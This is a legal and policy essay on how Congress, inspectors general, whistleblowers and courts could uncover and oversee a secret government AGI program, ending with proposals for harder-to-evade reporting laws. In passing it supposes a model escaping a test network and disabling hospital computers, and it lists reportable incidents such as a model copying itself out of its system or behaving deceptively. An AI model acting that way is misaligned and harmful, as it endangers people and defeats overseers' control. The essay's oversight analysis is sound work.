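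Members of the Gang of Eight asked to see the intelligence report. Gabbard's office told them it could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege". On February 24 Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two committees, called this unprecedented in a letter released by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). The privilege normally protects advice to a President, and the document was an intelligence report. Press accounts had identified the person discussed in the call as Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. Warner and Himes could not confirm this, but argued that if it were true, the privilege could not apply because Kushner was not a senior administration official. They asked whether Trump had personally claimed the privilege.

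Their letter also said that the complainant still had no security guidance. It is unclear whether the complainant ever received any. Gabbard left office in June. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Himes will become chairman of the House committee in January 2027. He plans to investigate retaliatory firings at the intelligence agencies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. In February he promised to keep pursuing the complaint, and as chairman he will have much more power to do so.

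### What an inspector general can find alone

The Intelligence Community Inspector General can open an investigation without waiting for a complaint, question agency employees and contractors, and read any relevant record. An agency may not refuse access solely because a record is classified or belongs to a restricted compartment. The inspector general cannot subpoena another government agency but can subpoena documents from a private company, which could be very useful if a laboratory held an AGI program's test results.

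Access is slower in practice than the statute suggests. The inspector general's report for October 2025 through March 2026 described "substantive delays" in getting information. The office has no direct connection to most other agencies' records, so it often has to ask the part of the agency that keeps them. The report said that the people under investigation may work closely with that part of the agency, or lead it, which creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction". An investigator who wanted an AGI model's usage logs might have to request them from the managers accused of misusing it.

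The Director can also prevent or stop an investigation, audit or review if he determines that this is necessary to protect "vital national security interests". He must send the intelligence committees a classified statement of his reasons within seven days, and the inspector general may send comments. The CIA director and the Secretary of Defense have similar powers over their own inspectors general.

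Openly stopping an inquiry into a secret AGI program would be risky for a Director, because his statement to the committees might be the first they had heard of the program. He might find it safer to let the inquiry continue and supply the records slowly. The law partly addresses this tactic by requiring the inspector general to certify twice a year whether he has had full access to information, and to alert the committees if he has tried every way of getting important documents and failed. These requirements help only if the inspector general knows which documents are missing and is willing to complain about his boss.

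### Who the inspectors general are

A President can remove an inspector general if he gives Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving either. That September, a federal judge ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, partly because Trump could give the notice and fire them again. The notice requirement therefore gives Congress a month to object but does not let it keep an inspector general in office.

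An administration can also influence the office without firing anyone. In May 2025, less than two weeks before the complainant finished filing, Gabbard placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the Intelligence Community Inspector General's office, where he continued to report to her. Gabbard's press secretary said Kirk was there as part of a transition team and had found evidence of political bias in the office. Representative Stephen Lynch (2025) accused Gabbard of attacking the office's independence and asked the acting inspector general for assurances that Kirk's placement had not compromised oversight of "Signalgate", a scandal over senior officials' use of the messaging app Signal to discuss military operations. It is not publicly known whether Kirk had any part in the complaint about Gabbard.

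Fox's record is evidence that a political background does not determine how an inspector general will behave. He had worked for Gabbard and thought little of the complaint, but he still pressed her for the guidance and delivered the complaint.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews how counterterrorism programs affect Americans' rights, might also have investigated an AGI program. The board has five seats and needs three members to act, but in January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left only one. A full board could investigate an AI system that searched for terrorists, but even a full board might have no authority over one that planned cyberattacks on a rival country.

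### An engineer at a private laboratory

Suppose a cleared engineer at a private AI laboratory maintains a classified model for the NSA and sees in its logs that officials are using it to search Americans' messages for critics of the President. Telling her manager might not stop them, because NSPM-11 requires contracts that keep companies from disabling a system the government depends on.

She could lawfully take what she knows to the Intelligence Community Inspector General. Since December 2024, the statute has treated such a disclosure as authorized even if she was not cleared for the information, provided she follows the security procedures. This would help if the logs belonged to a compartment she was never supposed to see, but it would not protect her if she took copies home.

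The engineer could not give classified details to a reporter, and she would have to be careful even with her own lawyer. Bakaj had Top Secret eligibility but still had to ask for access to his client's case, as he wrote to Gabbard (Bakaj, 2026). His co-counsel was Mark Zaid, whose clearance Trump had ordered revoked. The engineer could tell committee staff that she had filed a complaint. But if they asked the laboratory about the model, the November 2026 order on contractors would require the laboratory to report their request to the administration.

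Whether she could use the procedure to reach Congress would depend on the laboratory's customer. She would qualify if the laboratory were an NSA contractor, but might not if its contract were with an ordinary military command or if it had only an informal arrangement with the White House. In one recent case, someone accused a defense contractor of using Top Secret information to make products it sold to foreign militaries. The inspector general's office ruled that the complainant could not use the urgent concern procedure because their employer did not qualify. It referred the allegation to the Defense Department's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies, which could still investigate, but the complainant lost this way of reaching the intelligence committees.

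The type of misuse also matters. Searching Americans' messages at the NSA is plainly an intelligence activity, but the inspector general might decide that White House staff using the model to plan an election campaign is not. An engineer who thought the model was too dangerous to keep running could also have trouble, since officials might call her warning a policy disagreement. She would have a stronger complaint if she knew that the agency had lied to Congress about the test results, because a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity is itself an urgent concern.

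She would also need to persuade the inspector general within 14 days. The office received seven urgent concern complaints between October 2025 and March 2026 and sent none to Congress in that period. It found that three were not urgent concerns and that two came from people who could not use the procedure. One complainant withdrew, and one case was still open. These figures do not show that the office rejected good complaints. In one case, it cited the lack of documents and firsthand knowledge, then received more evidence after the 14 days had passed. The engineer has seen the logs herself, which would help, but the inspector general might need the NSA's cooperation to check them.

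The law forbids reprisals against a whistleblower and requires the inspector general to keep her name secret unless disclosure is unavoidable. But if only six people can read the program's logs, her managers may guess who complained. Other statutes prohibit agencies from punishing contractors' employees for lawful disclosures or revoking a clearance in retaliation. She would have to seek enforcement of most of these protections inside the executive branch, and under *Egan* a court probably could not decide whether she deserved to keep her clearance.

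That process can be slow. In the same six months, the inspector general's office finished six reprisal investigations and partly substantiated one. Four of the six had case numbers from 2023. The office was still evaluating 28 requests to review agencies' reprisal decisions. Some of the claims may have been baseless, but an engineer with a valid one could be out of work for years.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect people who report security weaknesses, legal violations and serious dangers at AI companies. As introduced, it would let a worker who suffered retaliation seek reinstatement and back pay, which could help the engineer if the laboratory fired her. But protecting her job would not by itself entitle her to share classified information with anyone not authorized to receive it.

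If the engineer confirmed on June 1, 2027, that she wanted to tell Congress, and the inspector general found her credible, the intelligence committees should have her complaint by June 22. If he could not decide whether she was credible, and the Director took as long as Gabbard's office did, eight congressional leaders might read a redacted copy in February 2028, and the officials could have kept using the model in the meantime.

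## Can a court force the President to reveal the program?

A court could probably make an agency reveal something about a secret AGI program, such as a list of the records it was withholding. A court is much less likely to order the agency to publish what the program's models can do. Judges almost never order a President personally to do anything (the 1974 order for Nixon's tapes is the famous exception), so plaintiffs normally sue the agency or official that holds the records. A person harmed by the program, a member of the public seeking its records, and a congressional committee would each face different obstacles.

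### Someone the program harmed

A federal court will hear a case only from a plaintiff with standing. She must show that the defendant has injured her, or is about to, and that a court order could help. This is difficult to show when the program is secret, because the proof of her injury is probably classified.

In 2008 Congress let the government monitor foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups, including Amnesty International, sued the day the law took effect. They worked with people the government probably wanted to monitor, and some had started flying abroad to talk to them instead of phoning. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that they had no standing to sue. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that their claim relied on a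 series of guesses about whom the government would target and which law it would use. The travel costs did not count, because plaintiffs cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that might not happen.

Alito also rejected the idea that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was monitoring the plaintiffs. He reasoned that terrorists could then sue to find out whether the government was monitoring them. He added that even if nobody would ever be able to challenge the law, that was no reason to find standing.

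Under *Clapper*, a critic of the President who merely suspected that an AGI system was reading her messages would lose. A leak might allow her case to proceed. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order that made Verizon hand over its customers' calling records. An appeals court later let the American Civil Liberties Union challenge the collection of those records because the ACLU was a Verizon customer. But Snowden faced criminal charges for the leak, and few people with access to an AGI program would take that risk.

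### The state secrets privilege

A plaintiff who has standing may still lose her evidence. The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. The main precedent is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment, and nine of the 13 people aboard died. The widows of three civilians sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge, so he ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed that result, 6 to 3, and set out a procedure:

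1. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege.
2. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the harder the judge should look.
3. If the danger is real, the evidence stays out, however badly the plaintiff needs it. A judge who can see the danger from the circumstances should not insist on reading the document.

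The justices never read the accident report, and the widows settled. By 2000 the Air Force had declassified it, and the daughter of one of the dead men found a copy through the internet. The report described an engine fire and showed that the Air Force had skipped required changes to keep the engines from overheating. It contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, arguing that the government had deceived the Court. An appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that the government's original claim could have referred to the workings of the bomber itself. That is possible, but a judge could have checked the claim in an afternoon by reading the report.

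An AGI program could produce a similar case. Suppose its model escaped from a test network and shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient died. The family would want the agency's record of the failure. That record might contain both evidence of carelessness and a description of how to break into hospital computers. A judge who followed *Reynolds* strictly might never read it to find out how much there was of each.

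The Supreme Court strengthened the privilege twice in March 2022. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, the CIA prisoner Abu Zubaydah wanted documents and testimony from two psychologists who had designed his interrogation as CIA contractors. He planned to give the evidence to Polish prosecutors investigating a secret prison in their country. Although a European court had already found that the prison existed, the justices let the government refuse to confirm it, reasoning that foreign intelligence services need to trust the United States not to confirm such secrets. They also treated the contractors' testimony as equivalent to confirmation by the CIA. An administration could use the same argument to stop a former engineer at an AI company from testifying about a program that newspapers had already described. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented. He thought the Court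 was protecting something everyone knew, and he cited the *Reynolds* accident report as a warning.

The next day the Court decided *FBI v. Fazaga*. Three Muslim men in California said an FBI informant had spied on them because of their religion. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires judges to read certain surveillance records in private and decide whether the surveillance was lawful. An appeals court had held that this procedure replaced the privilege. The justices unanimously disagreed because the Act does not mention the privilege, but they did not decide whether Congress could replace it with clearer language. The men had sued in 2011 and still had no final ruling in December 2024, when an appeals court sent their religious discrimination claims back to the trial judge.

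Even a plaintiff who has seen a secret document may not be able to use it in court. In 2004 the Treasury Department accidentally gave lawyers for Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity, a Top Secret record that apparently showed the government had monitored their calls under President Bush's warrantless surveillance program. The FBI took the document back, and an appeals court ruled that the lawyers could not rely even on their memory of it. The plaintiffs won in the trial court in 2010 using only public evidence, but the appeals court reversed that decision in 2012 because Congress had not allowed this kind of claim for damages against the government.

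The Trump administration used the state secrets privilege in 2025 to protect facts that seemed much less sensitive. In March it flew migrants to a prison in El Salvador while Judge James Boasberg was trying to stop the flights, then invoked the privilege when he asked for the departure and landing times. Officials had already publicized the flights on social media, and Boasberg wrote that he doubted the details were state secrets. Even without them, he found probable cause that officials were in contempt, but appeals then stalled the inquiry. In May Judge Paula Xinis complained that the government wanted her to take its word for a similar claim about its efforts to return Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had wrongly deported. These judges were more willing to question the privilege than the justices were in 1953. But few judges could tell whether a model's test score was dangerous to reveal,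 because that takes technical knowledge that understanding a flight schedule does not.

### When a contractor sues

A company working on the program would know much more than an outsider, and if the government stopped paying it, it could show an injury without relying on a leak. It still might not get a ruling. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to build a stealth aircraft, the A-12. The project ran late and over budget, and in 1991 the Navy canceled it and demanded $1.35 billion back. The companies said the delays were partly the government's fault because it had not shared what it knew about stealth technology. Lower courts found that they could not examine this defense without exposing military secrets.

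In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously left both sides where they had been when they went to court. The companies kept the $1.35 billion but could not collect more, and the Navy could not collect anything. The Court reasoned that it would be unfair to enforce the contract against companies that could not present their defense. The parties settled in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation.

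This rule protects whichever side already has the money. An AI company that the government had paid in advance might not mind it, but one that had trained a model at its own expense and was waiting for payment could lose a lot of money, so it would have a strong reason to keep officials happy instead of suing them. If the contract itself was secret, the company might not be able to sue at all. The Supreme Court held in 1876 that a Civil War spy's estate could not sue for his pay, because the case would reveal a relationship both sides had agreed to keep secret.

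The privilege can also protect a contractor from private lawsuits. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted 6 to 5 to dismiss a case against a Boeing subsidiary that had allegedly planned flights taking prisoners to CIA interrogations. The government was not the defendant but had joined the case to get it dismissed.

The government has less freedom to withhold evidence in a criminal case, because it can't fairly prosecute someone while hiding evidence they need. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, if a judge decides that a defendant needs a classified document, prosecutors must offer an adequate substitute or risk losing the charges. An engineer on trial for leaking a program's test results might obtain more evidence than a family suing over a death. She and her lawyers, who would need security clearances, would see it under a court order that kept it from the public.

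### Asking for the records

Anyone whose request is refused can sue under the Freedom of Information Act without showing any other injury. As written, the act's Exemption 1 lets an agency withhold national security records only if they are "in fact properly classified" under the President's order. The agency must prove that they are, and a judge decides the question afresh and may read the records in private. When President Gerald Ford vetoed these rules in 1974, he asked Congress to let an agency win whenever it had a "reasonable basis" for its decision. Congress overrode the veto without adopting his standard, as Center for National Security Studies (1999) and three other groups pointed out in a Supreme Court brief.

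In practice, judges have still come close to Ford's standard. The committee that negotiated the final bill expected them to give "substantial weight" to an agency's explanation, and they usually do. A judge doesn't have to read the records if the explanation is detailed and she sees no sign of bad faith. In 2012 a trial judge in Washington took the unusual step of ordering the release of a classified paper about old trade negotiations, because the government had not explained how releasing it could do harm. The D.C. Circuit reversed him the next year. A court that defers to officials about an old trade proposal seems unlikely to overrule them about a model that can attack military networks.

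The brief came from one of the rare cases in which a requester had won, with an appeals court ordering the government to release a classified British letter about an extradition. The government told the Supreme Court that judges owed it "utmost deference". It then declassified the letter before the justices could hear the case and asked them to throw out the lower court's decision, which they did. The requester got the letter, but later requesters could not use the decision as precedent.

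Exemption 3 can be even easier for an agency to use, because it covers records that another statute allows the agency to keep secret, even if they aren't classified. One such statute lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its functions and activities. If the NSA ran an AGI program, the public would probably be less able to learn about it than if any other agency did, although Congress would be more able to.

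The Defense Department used Exemption 3 to withhold records about Project Maven, a program that used AI, with Google's help, to find possible targets in drone footage. The Intercept asked for records of Google's work in 2018. The department found 5,000 pages and withheld all of them as "critical infrastructure security information". The law that created this category gives examples such as explosives, hazardous chemicals and pipelines. Lisa Hershman, a senior department official, argued in a December 2018 memo that any information about Maven, "individually or in the aggregate", could help an adversary find weaknesses in the department's approach to AI. She conceded that releasing it would have some public value.

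Some of those 5,000 pages probably did describe real weaknesses, but it is hard to believe that all of them did. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told The Intercept that a blanket refusal saves an agency from reviewing records one by one. The memo is evidence that an agency will try this with AI records, but it doesn't show whether a judge would accept it. Hershman's argument about information "in the aggregate" would fit an AGI program well, and an agency risks nothing by making it until someone spends the money to sue.

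An agency can also refuse to say whether it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. In 2010, for example, a privacy group asked the NSA for its communications with Google about a Chinese cyberattack on the company. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any, and in 2012 the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. A request for the NSA's agreements with an AI company would probably get the same answer.

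Official statements can defeat a Glomar response. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the CIA could not refuse to say whether it had records about drone strikes, because the President and other officials had discussed the strikes in public. The CIA then admitted that it had thousands of records but withheld almost all of them. In a related case brought by the New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union, another appeals court released part of the legal memo behind a drone strike on an American citizen. The release came in June 2014, four years after the Times first requested the memo.

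But a President's boasts may not be enough to force the release of records. In 2017 Trump tweeted about ending "massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments to Syrian rebels", and the New York Times asked the CIA for records of the payments. An appeals court held in 2020 that the tweet was too ambiguous to count as official confirmation. An administration could therefore praise its AI breakthroughs in general terms without having to release anything. The Freedom of Information Act also doesn't cover the President's close advisers, the National Security Council or a company's own files. A program run from the White House on a company's computers might therefore leave few records that anyone could request.

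### Congress and its subpoenas

A congressional committee can demand documents or testimony with a subpoena. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so this power will belong to the President's opponents for the first time in his second term. If an official refuses, Congress has three ways to enforce the subpoena:

- **Criminal contempt.** The full chamber votes and sends the case to the U.S. attorney in Washington, who works for the President. The law describes prosecution as the attorney's "duty", but OLC concluded in 1984 that he need not prosecute an official who withheld information because the President claimed executive privilege.
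- **A civil lawsuit.** The House can authorize a committee to sue, though courts have not settled whether it may. The Senate has a statute that allows such suits, but the statute excludes federal officials who refuse on official grounds.
- **Arrest.** Either chamber can send its own officer to detain someone. Congress last did this in the 1930s, and a standoff with an official's armed guards is hard to imagine.

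The administration can also refuse on grounds other than privilege. According to Executive Functions, the Justice Department told a House committee in April 2026 that Pam Bondi would not appear for a deposition because the subpoena had named her as attorney general and she no longer held the job.

A committee might have more success asking the AI company. A private company can't claim executive privilege for itself, and its executives could be prosecuted for contempt if the attorney general were willing. But the administration could go to court to stop the company from complying. In 1976, a House subcommittee led by John Moss subpoenaed letters in which the FBI had asked the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) to help with wiretaps on national security grounds. AT&T was ready to comply, but President Ford's Justice Department sued, and Judge Oliver Gasch blocked the company from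 handing over the letters.

On appeal, the Justice Department argued that the President has final authority over national security secrets, and Moss argued that courts may not interfere with a congressional investigation. The D.C. Circuit accepted neither absolute claim and told the two sides to negotiate. When they reached an impasse, the court set up a procedure in which the subcommittee would receive edited versions of the FBI's memos, its staff could compare a sample with the unedited originals, and a judge would settle disputes over the editing.

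*United States v. AT&T* is the best precedent for a committee investigating an AGI program. It shows that a court can supervise access to national security records without publishing them or deciding the constitutional question. Staff who checked a sample of the originals could also catch an agency that had left out its bad test results, a problem that a reporting law alone doesn't solve. But the appeals court only managed a negotiation between two sides already close to a deal. And under the November 2026 order on contractors, an administration might not need to sue to stop a company from complying.

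Later cases have mostly shown how long a President can delay. In *Trump v. Mazars*, the Supreme Court set a new test for House committees' subpoenas of Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks, then sent the case back for lower courts to apply it, without deciding whether the committees could get the records. Those were private papers, and the Court might give a President more protection for military secrets, or less for records that Congress pays an agency to produce.

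The House also sued Donald McGahn, Trump's first White House counsel, for defying a subpoena to testify about the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Trump claimed that his close advisers were completely immune from such subpoenas. A trial judge rejected that claim, but a panel of the D.C. Circuit then ruled that courts couldn't hear the case. The full D.C. Circuit disagreed with the panel in August 2020. The same month, the panel ruled that the case should be dismissed for a different reason, because no statute authorized the House to sue. The full court agreed to reconsider that ruling too, but the two sides settled first.

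### Lawsuits over a reporting statute

If an administration ignored a reporting law, members of Congress might want to sue without waiting for their chamber to vote. The Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual members usually lack standing to sue over an injury to Congress as a whole. *Maloney v. Murphy* tested whether a statute can give them a right of their own. Under a 1928 law, an agency "shall" provide information that any seven members of the House's main oversight committee request. In 2017 a group of Democrats on the committee used the law to request records about Trump's lease of a government building for his Washington hotel. The agency refused, and they sued.

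In December 2020 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 that the members had standing. The law had given them a personal right to the information, so the refusal injured them much as an agency injures an ordinary person by denying her records request. After the Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, the members dropped their lawsuit and the justices vacated the ruling. Other courts may still find its reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

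A more recent case helps members of Congress somewhat. In December 2025, Judge Jia Cobb let House Democrats challenge limits on visits to immigration detention centers, relying on a law that protects members' access. But that was a trial judge's preliminary ruling, and the members weren't seeking classified information.

Members would also have to choose their legal claim carefully. The Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a President who exceeds his power under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Notice & Comment criticized three D.C. Circuit panels for reading that case too broadly and using it to block separation-of-powers claims that really concern a breach of statute. If other judges follow those panels, members who have no right to sue under a reporting law could not get around that by calling the violation unconstitutional.

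| Case | What Congress or its members wanted | Time from first request | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AT&T* | FBI wiretap letters | About 2½ years (1976–1978) | A settlement |
| McGahn | His testimony | Just over 2 years (2019–2021) | A closed interview, after Trump had left office |
| *Mazars* | Trump's financial records | Almost 3½ years (2019–2022) | A settlement for some records, after Trump had left office |
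| *Maloney* | Records of the hotel lease | More than 6 years (2017–2023) | The members dropped the case |

None of these cases produced a final Supreme Court ruling on whether a committee can sue an executive official for information. The Court has also never decided whether a judge may order a President's subordinates to give Congress classified records that he wants to withhold.

### How judges treat security claims about AI

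The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best recent evidence of how judges handle claims about AI and national security. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth excluded Claude from the department's supply chain. He used a 2018 law against "supply chain risk", defined partly as the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function.

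The D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the military can't keep using old ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He did not think it mattered whether the company's motives were good.

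The government had argued that judicial deference is "at its apex" for predictions about national security, Law & Crime reported. The majority did not go quite that far, but called for "more deference" on such questions. Earlier, in April, the court had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

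Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered sabotage and similar deception and did not apply to a company that openly enforced its contract. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could make the law a way to pressure contractors.

Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in northern California, had reached a different result a month earlier in a case about a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a narrower law. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim" and found that the government had retaliated illegally behind an "empty invocation of national security". The D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with her reading of the narrower law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to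 rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

Neither case was about secrecy. Anthropic knew how its own model worked, and the Defense Department gave the company its reasons and supporting materials, so the company could dispute them. Someone challenging a secret AGI program would have neither advantage. Tuli (2026) argued in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that courts must separate real security judgments from excuses. Lin could do that because officials had attacked Anthropic in public. If officials gave their real reasons only in classified memos, a judge would have little to compare with the official explanation.

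Under the majority's method, Congress could still use a reporting law to get some information. Katsas deferred on how dangerous Claude was, but he interpreted the statute himself. A court that did the same with a reporting law might make an agency send the required report but let it decide which details were too sensitive to include.

### Orders a court could realistically give

If a secret AGI program began in June 2027 and reporters revealed its existence six months later, the requests below would probably have very different outcomes.

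| Possible order | Who would ask for it | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Search for records and explain each refusal | A requester | Good, unless the agency can still refuse to confirm or deny that it has any |
| Release budget totals, contract dates and other unclassified parts | A requester | Fair |
| Publish the model's test results or instructions | A requester | Very poor |
| Let the judge read a failure report in private | An injured person | Fair, but the judge might then dismiss the case |
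| Let cleared committee staff check a sample of test records | A House committee | Possible after long negotiations |
| Send Congress a report that a statute requires | A committee or its members | Untested |

The last order would be the most valuable, and it is less far-fetched than the lack of precedents suggests. Courts regularly order agencies to do what Congress has required. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited such orders to specific actions that the law clearly requires. The duty to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" is probably too general. The Defense Department's duty to give 30 days' notice of a new special access program is specific enough, and a judge could enforce it without reading any test results. The judge could direct the order to the Secretary of Defense rather than the President.

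The judge would first have to find that the plaintiff had standing and a right to sue, and *Maloney* no longer settles either question. The Secretary could then send a notice with very little in it, since the statute doesn't list what a notice must include. If he still refused to send one, or the President claimed a constitutional right to withhold it, the case would go to appeal.

A House committee would also face a deadline. A subpoena it issued in January 2028 would expire with that Congress in January 2029, and the *AT&T*, McGahn and *Mazars* disputes each lasted more than two years. Courts can move faster. In August 2021 the House committee investigating the January 6 attack requested Trump's White House records, and about five months later the Supreme Court refused to block their release. But Joe Biden, then President, supported the release. The next House could reissue the 2028 subpoena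 if its majority still wanted the information.

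## How could a reporting law for AGI be made harder to evade?

A carefully drafted reporting law can reduce the number of points at which an official's private judgment decides whether Congress hears anything at all. It can make officials send a report, but it can't by itself make the report complete, and members won't know what to ask about a program they have never heard of. Even an extensive report could be useless. Patel asks whether members would need all of an AI system's output, an inventory of it, or perhaps case studies and simulations, and nobody has settled this.

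The best draft to start from is the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on June 2. It would require the Defense Department to notify both armed services committees 15 days before first using AI in certain high-risk areas, such as lethal targeting or cyberattacks. The notice would have to describe the application and its safeguards, summarize its testing, and identify the people accountable for it. Current law on special access programs requires none of this. But an official could still evade the bill in several ways.

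### What starts the clock

The bill requires contractors to report only if they provide "frontier" models, and a model is "frontier" only if the Secretary of Defense designates it. The 15-day notice applies to operational use, which excludes testing and experiments in a controlled environment. A Secretary who wanted to keep an AGI program secret could leave the model undesignated and keep describing its use as an experiment.

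A reporting law would be harder to evade if its triggers were measurable. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends reports at regular intervals, when computing power passes set thresholds, and when a project detects concerning capabilities. Officials can dispute whether a capability is concerning more easily than they can dispute a date or the amount of computing used. Developers can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

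The law should count all the operations used to train a model, including those used to train any earlier model it builds on, no matter who did the training. Suppose a company used 5 × 10²⁷ operations to train a model it never released, and an agency used another 10²⁵ to adapt it for classified work. If the law counted only the government's own training, the program would reach just a tenth of Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, even though the company's training used fifty times the threshold.

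Computing thresholds also become less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A spending trigger is a useful backup, as long as it includes the value of services a company gives away. Otherwise a company could lend the White House a small, very capable model for free, and no trigger would apply.

An administration would object, as OLC did in 1998, that fixed rules take away the President's freedom to decide case by case what Congress should know. Fixed rules do this by design, but the objection is weaker against a reporting trigger than against a demand for details, because the trigger alone reveals only that a program exists and its approximate size.

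### Who gets the report, and what goes in it

The law should require reports to the full intelligence, armed services and appropriations committees, regardless of which agency runs the program. An administration then couldn't avoid reporting by moving the program from the NSA to a nuclear weapons laboratory. Davidson and colleagues would also inform expert bodies, independent auditors, a significant number of the project's own employees, and several legislators from every major party.

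Deeks proposes a Joint Committee on AI, along with reporting duties modeled on those for covert action and risky cyber operations. A single committee could build up expertise, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was meant to do after 1946. But it could also grow too close to the program, and the existing committees would probably fight to keep their jurisdiction. According to Patel, Deeks recognizes the more basic difficulty that members of both parties see AI as the key to competing with China and may not want much oversight.

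Davidson and colleagues say a project should disclose what its models can do, who uses them and for what, how much computing each use takes, the model specifications, and the safeguards. This includes models that never leave the project, because those may be doing the research on the next generation. They also suggest recording a digital fingerprint of a model right after training, so that people can detect tampering. If each report included the fingerprint, congressional staff could check that the model the agency tested was the one officials were using.

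Gillibrand's bill covers incidents well, including a model trying to copy itself out of the system that holds it, deceptive behavior, and automated research toward more powerful AI. A contractor would have 72 hours to report a theft and seven days to report worrying behavior, and the Secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. Congress should hear of a theft within ten days. But under a rule of construction, nothing in this section of the bill requires disclosure "in a manner inconsistent with the protection of classified information". A lawyer could read this as a requirement to use secure channels or as permission to send nothing. A better draft would state that giving the information to the committees in a secure room is consistent with protecting it.

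Logs of how the system is used would be the most useful records. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes that Congress require comprehensive logging, make the logs federal records, and have software flag suspicious activity to oversight bodies such as congressional committees. Logs would show what people actually asked the system to do, which is the question officials could most easily evade in a briefing. The claim of privilege would also be strongest for logs, because the questions that the President's advisers ask a model while thinking through a decision look a lot like confidential advice. Congress could reduce the conflict by asking first for the account, time, purpose and computing used, and asking for the text only when something looked wrong.

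### Signatures

Officials who leave a bad test result out of a report may not break any law if nobody has promised that the report is complete. Requiring an official to sign a certification that it is complete would change that, because the federal false-statement law covers documents that a statute requires officials to submit to Congress. Someone who knowingly lies in one, or schemes to conceal an important fact, can go to prison for up to five years.

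An official who knows nothing about a program can sign a false statement about it without lying. The law should therefore require the agency head to question the program's staff in writing before signing, and require the program's manager to sign too.

Enforcement would still depend on the Justice Department. In March 2013 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Snowden's leaks showed within months that it did. Clapper apologized, but prosecutors never charged him, and the statute of limitations expired in 2018. A President can also pardon anyone who signs. The threat of prosecution would probably work best on career managers, who may expect to serve under the next administration and cannot count on a pardon from the current one.

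### Companies and congressional staff

A reporting law would be harder to evade if contractors also had to send a brief notice directly to the congressional committees. Under Gillibrand's bill, contractors would report to the Defense Department, so the committees would learn only what the Secretary passed on. The November 2026 order tells contractors to withhold whatever the administration considers privileged, but an executive order can't override a valid statute. The administration would have to argue that the Constitution forbids the notice. That argument would be harder to make about a model's name and delivery date than about a company's account of how the President's advisers use the model.

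Congress also needs people who can understand the reports it receives. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) proposes a Congressional AI Research Office so that Congress wouldn't have to rely on experts who work for the President. The office would have majority, minority and nonpartisan staff, cleared experts and secure computers, and members of Congress could try out prototypes there.

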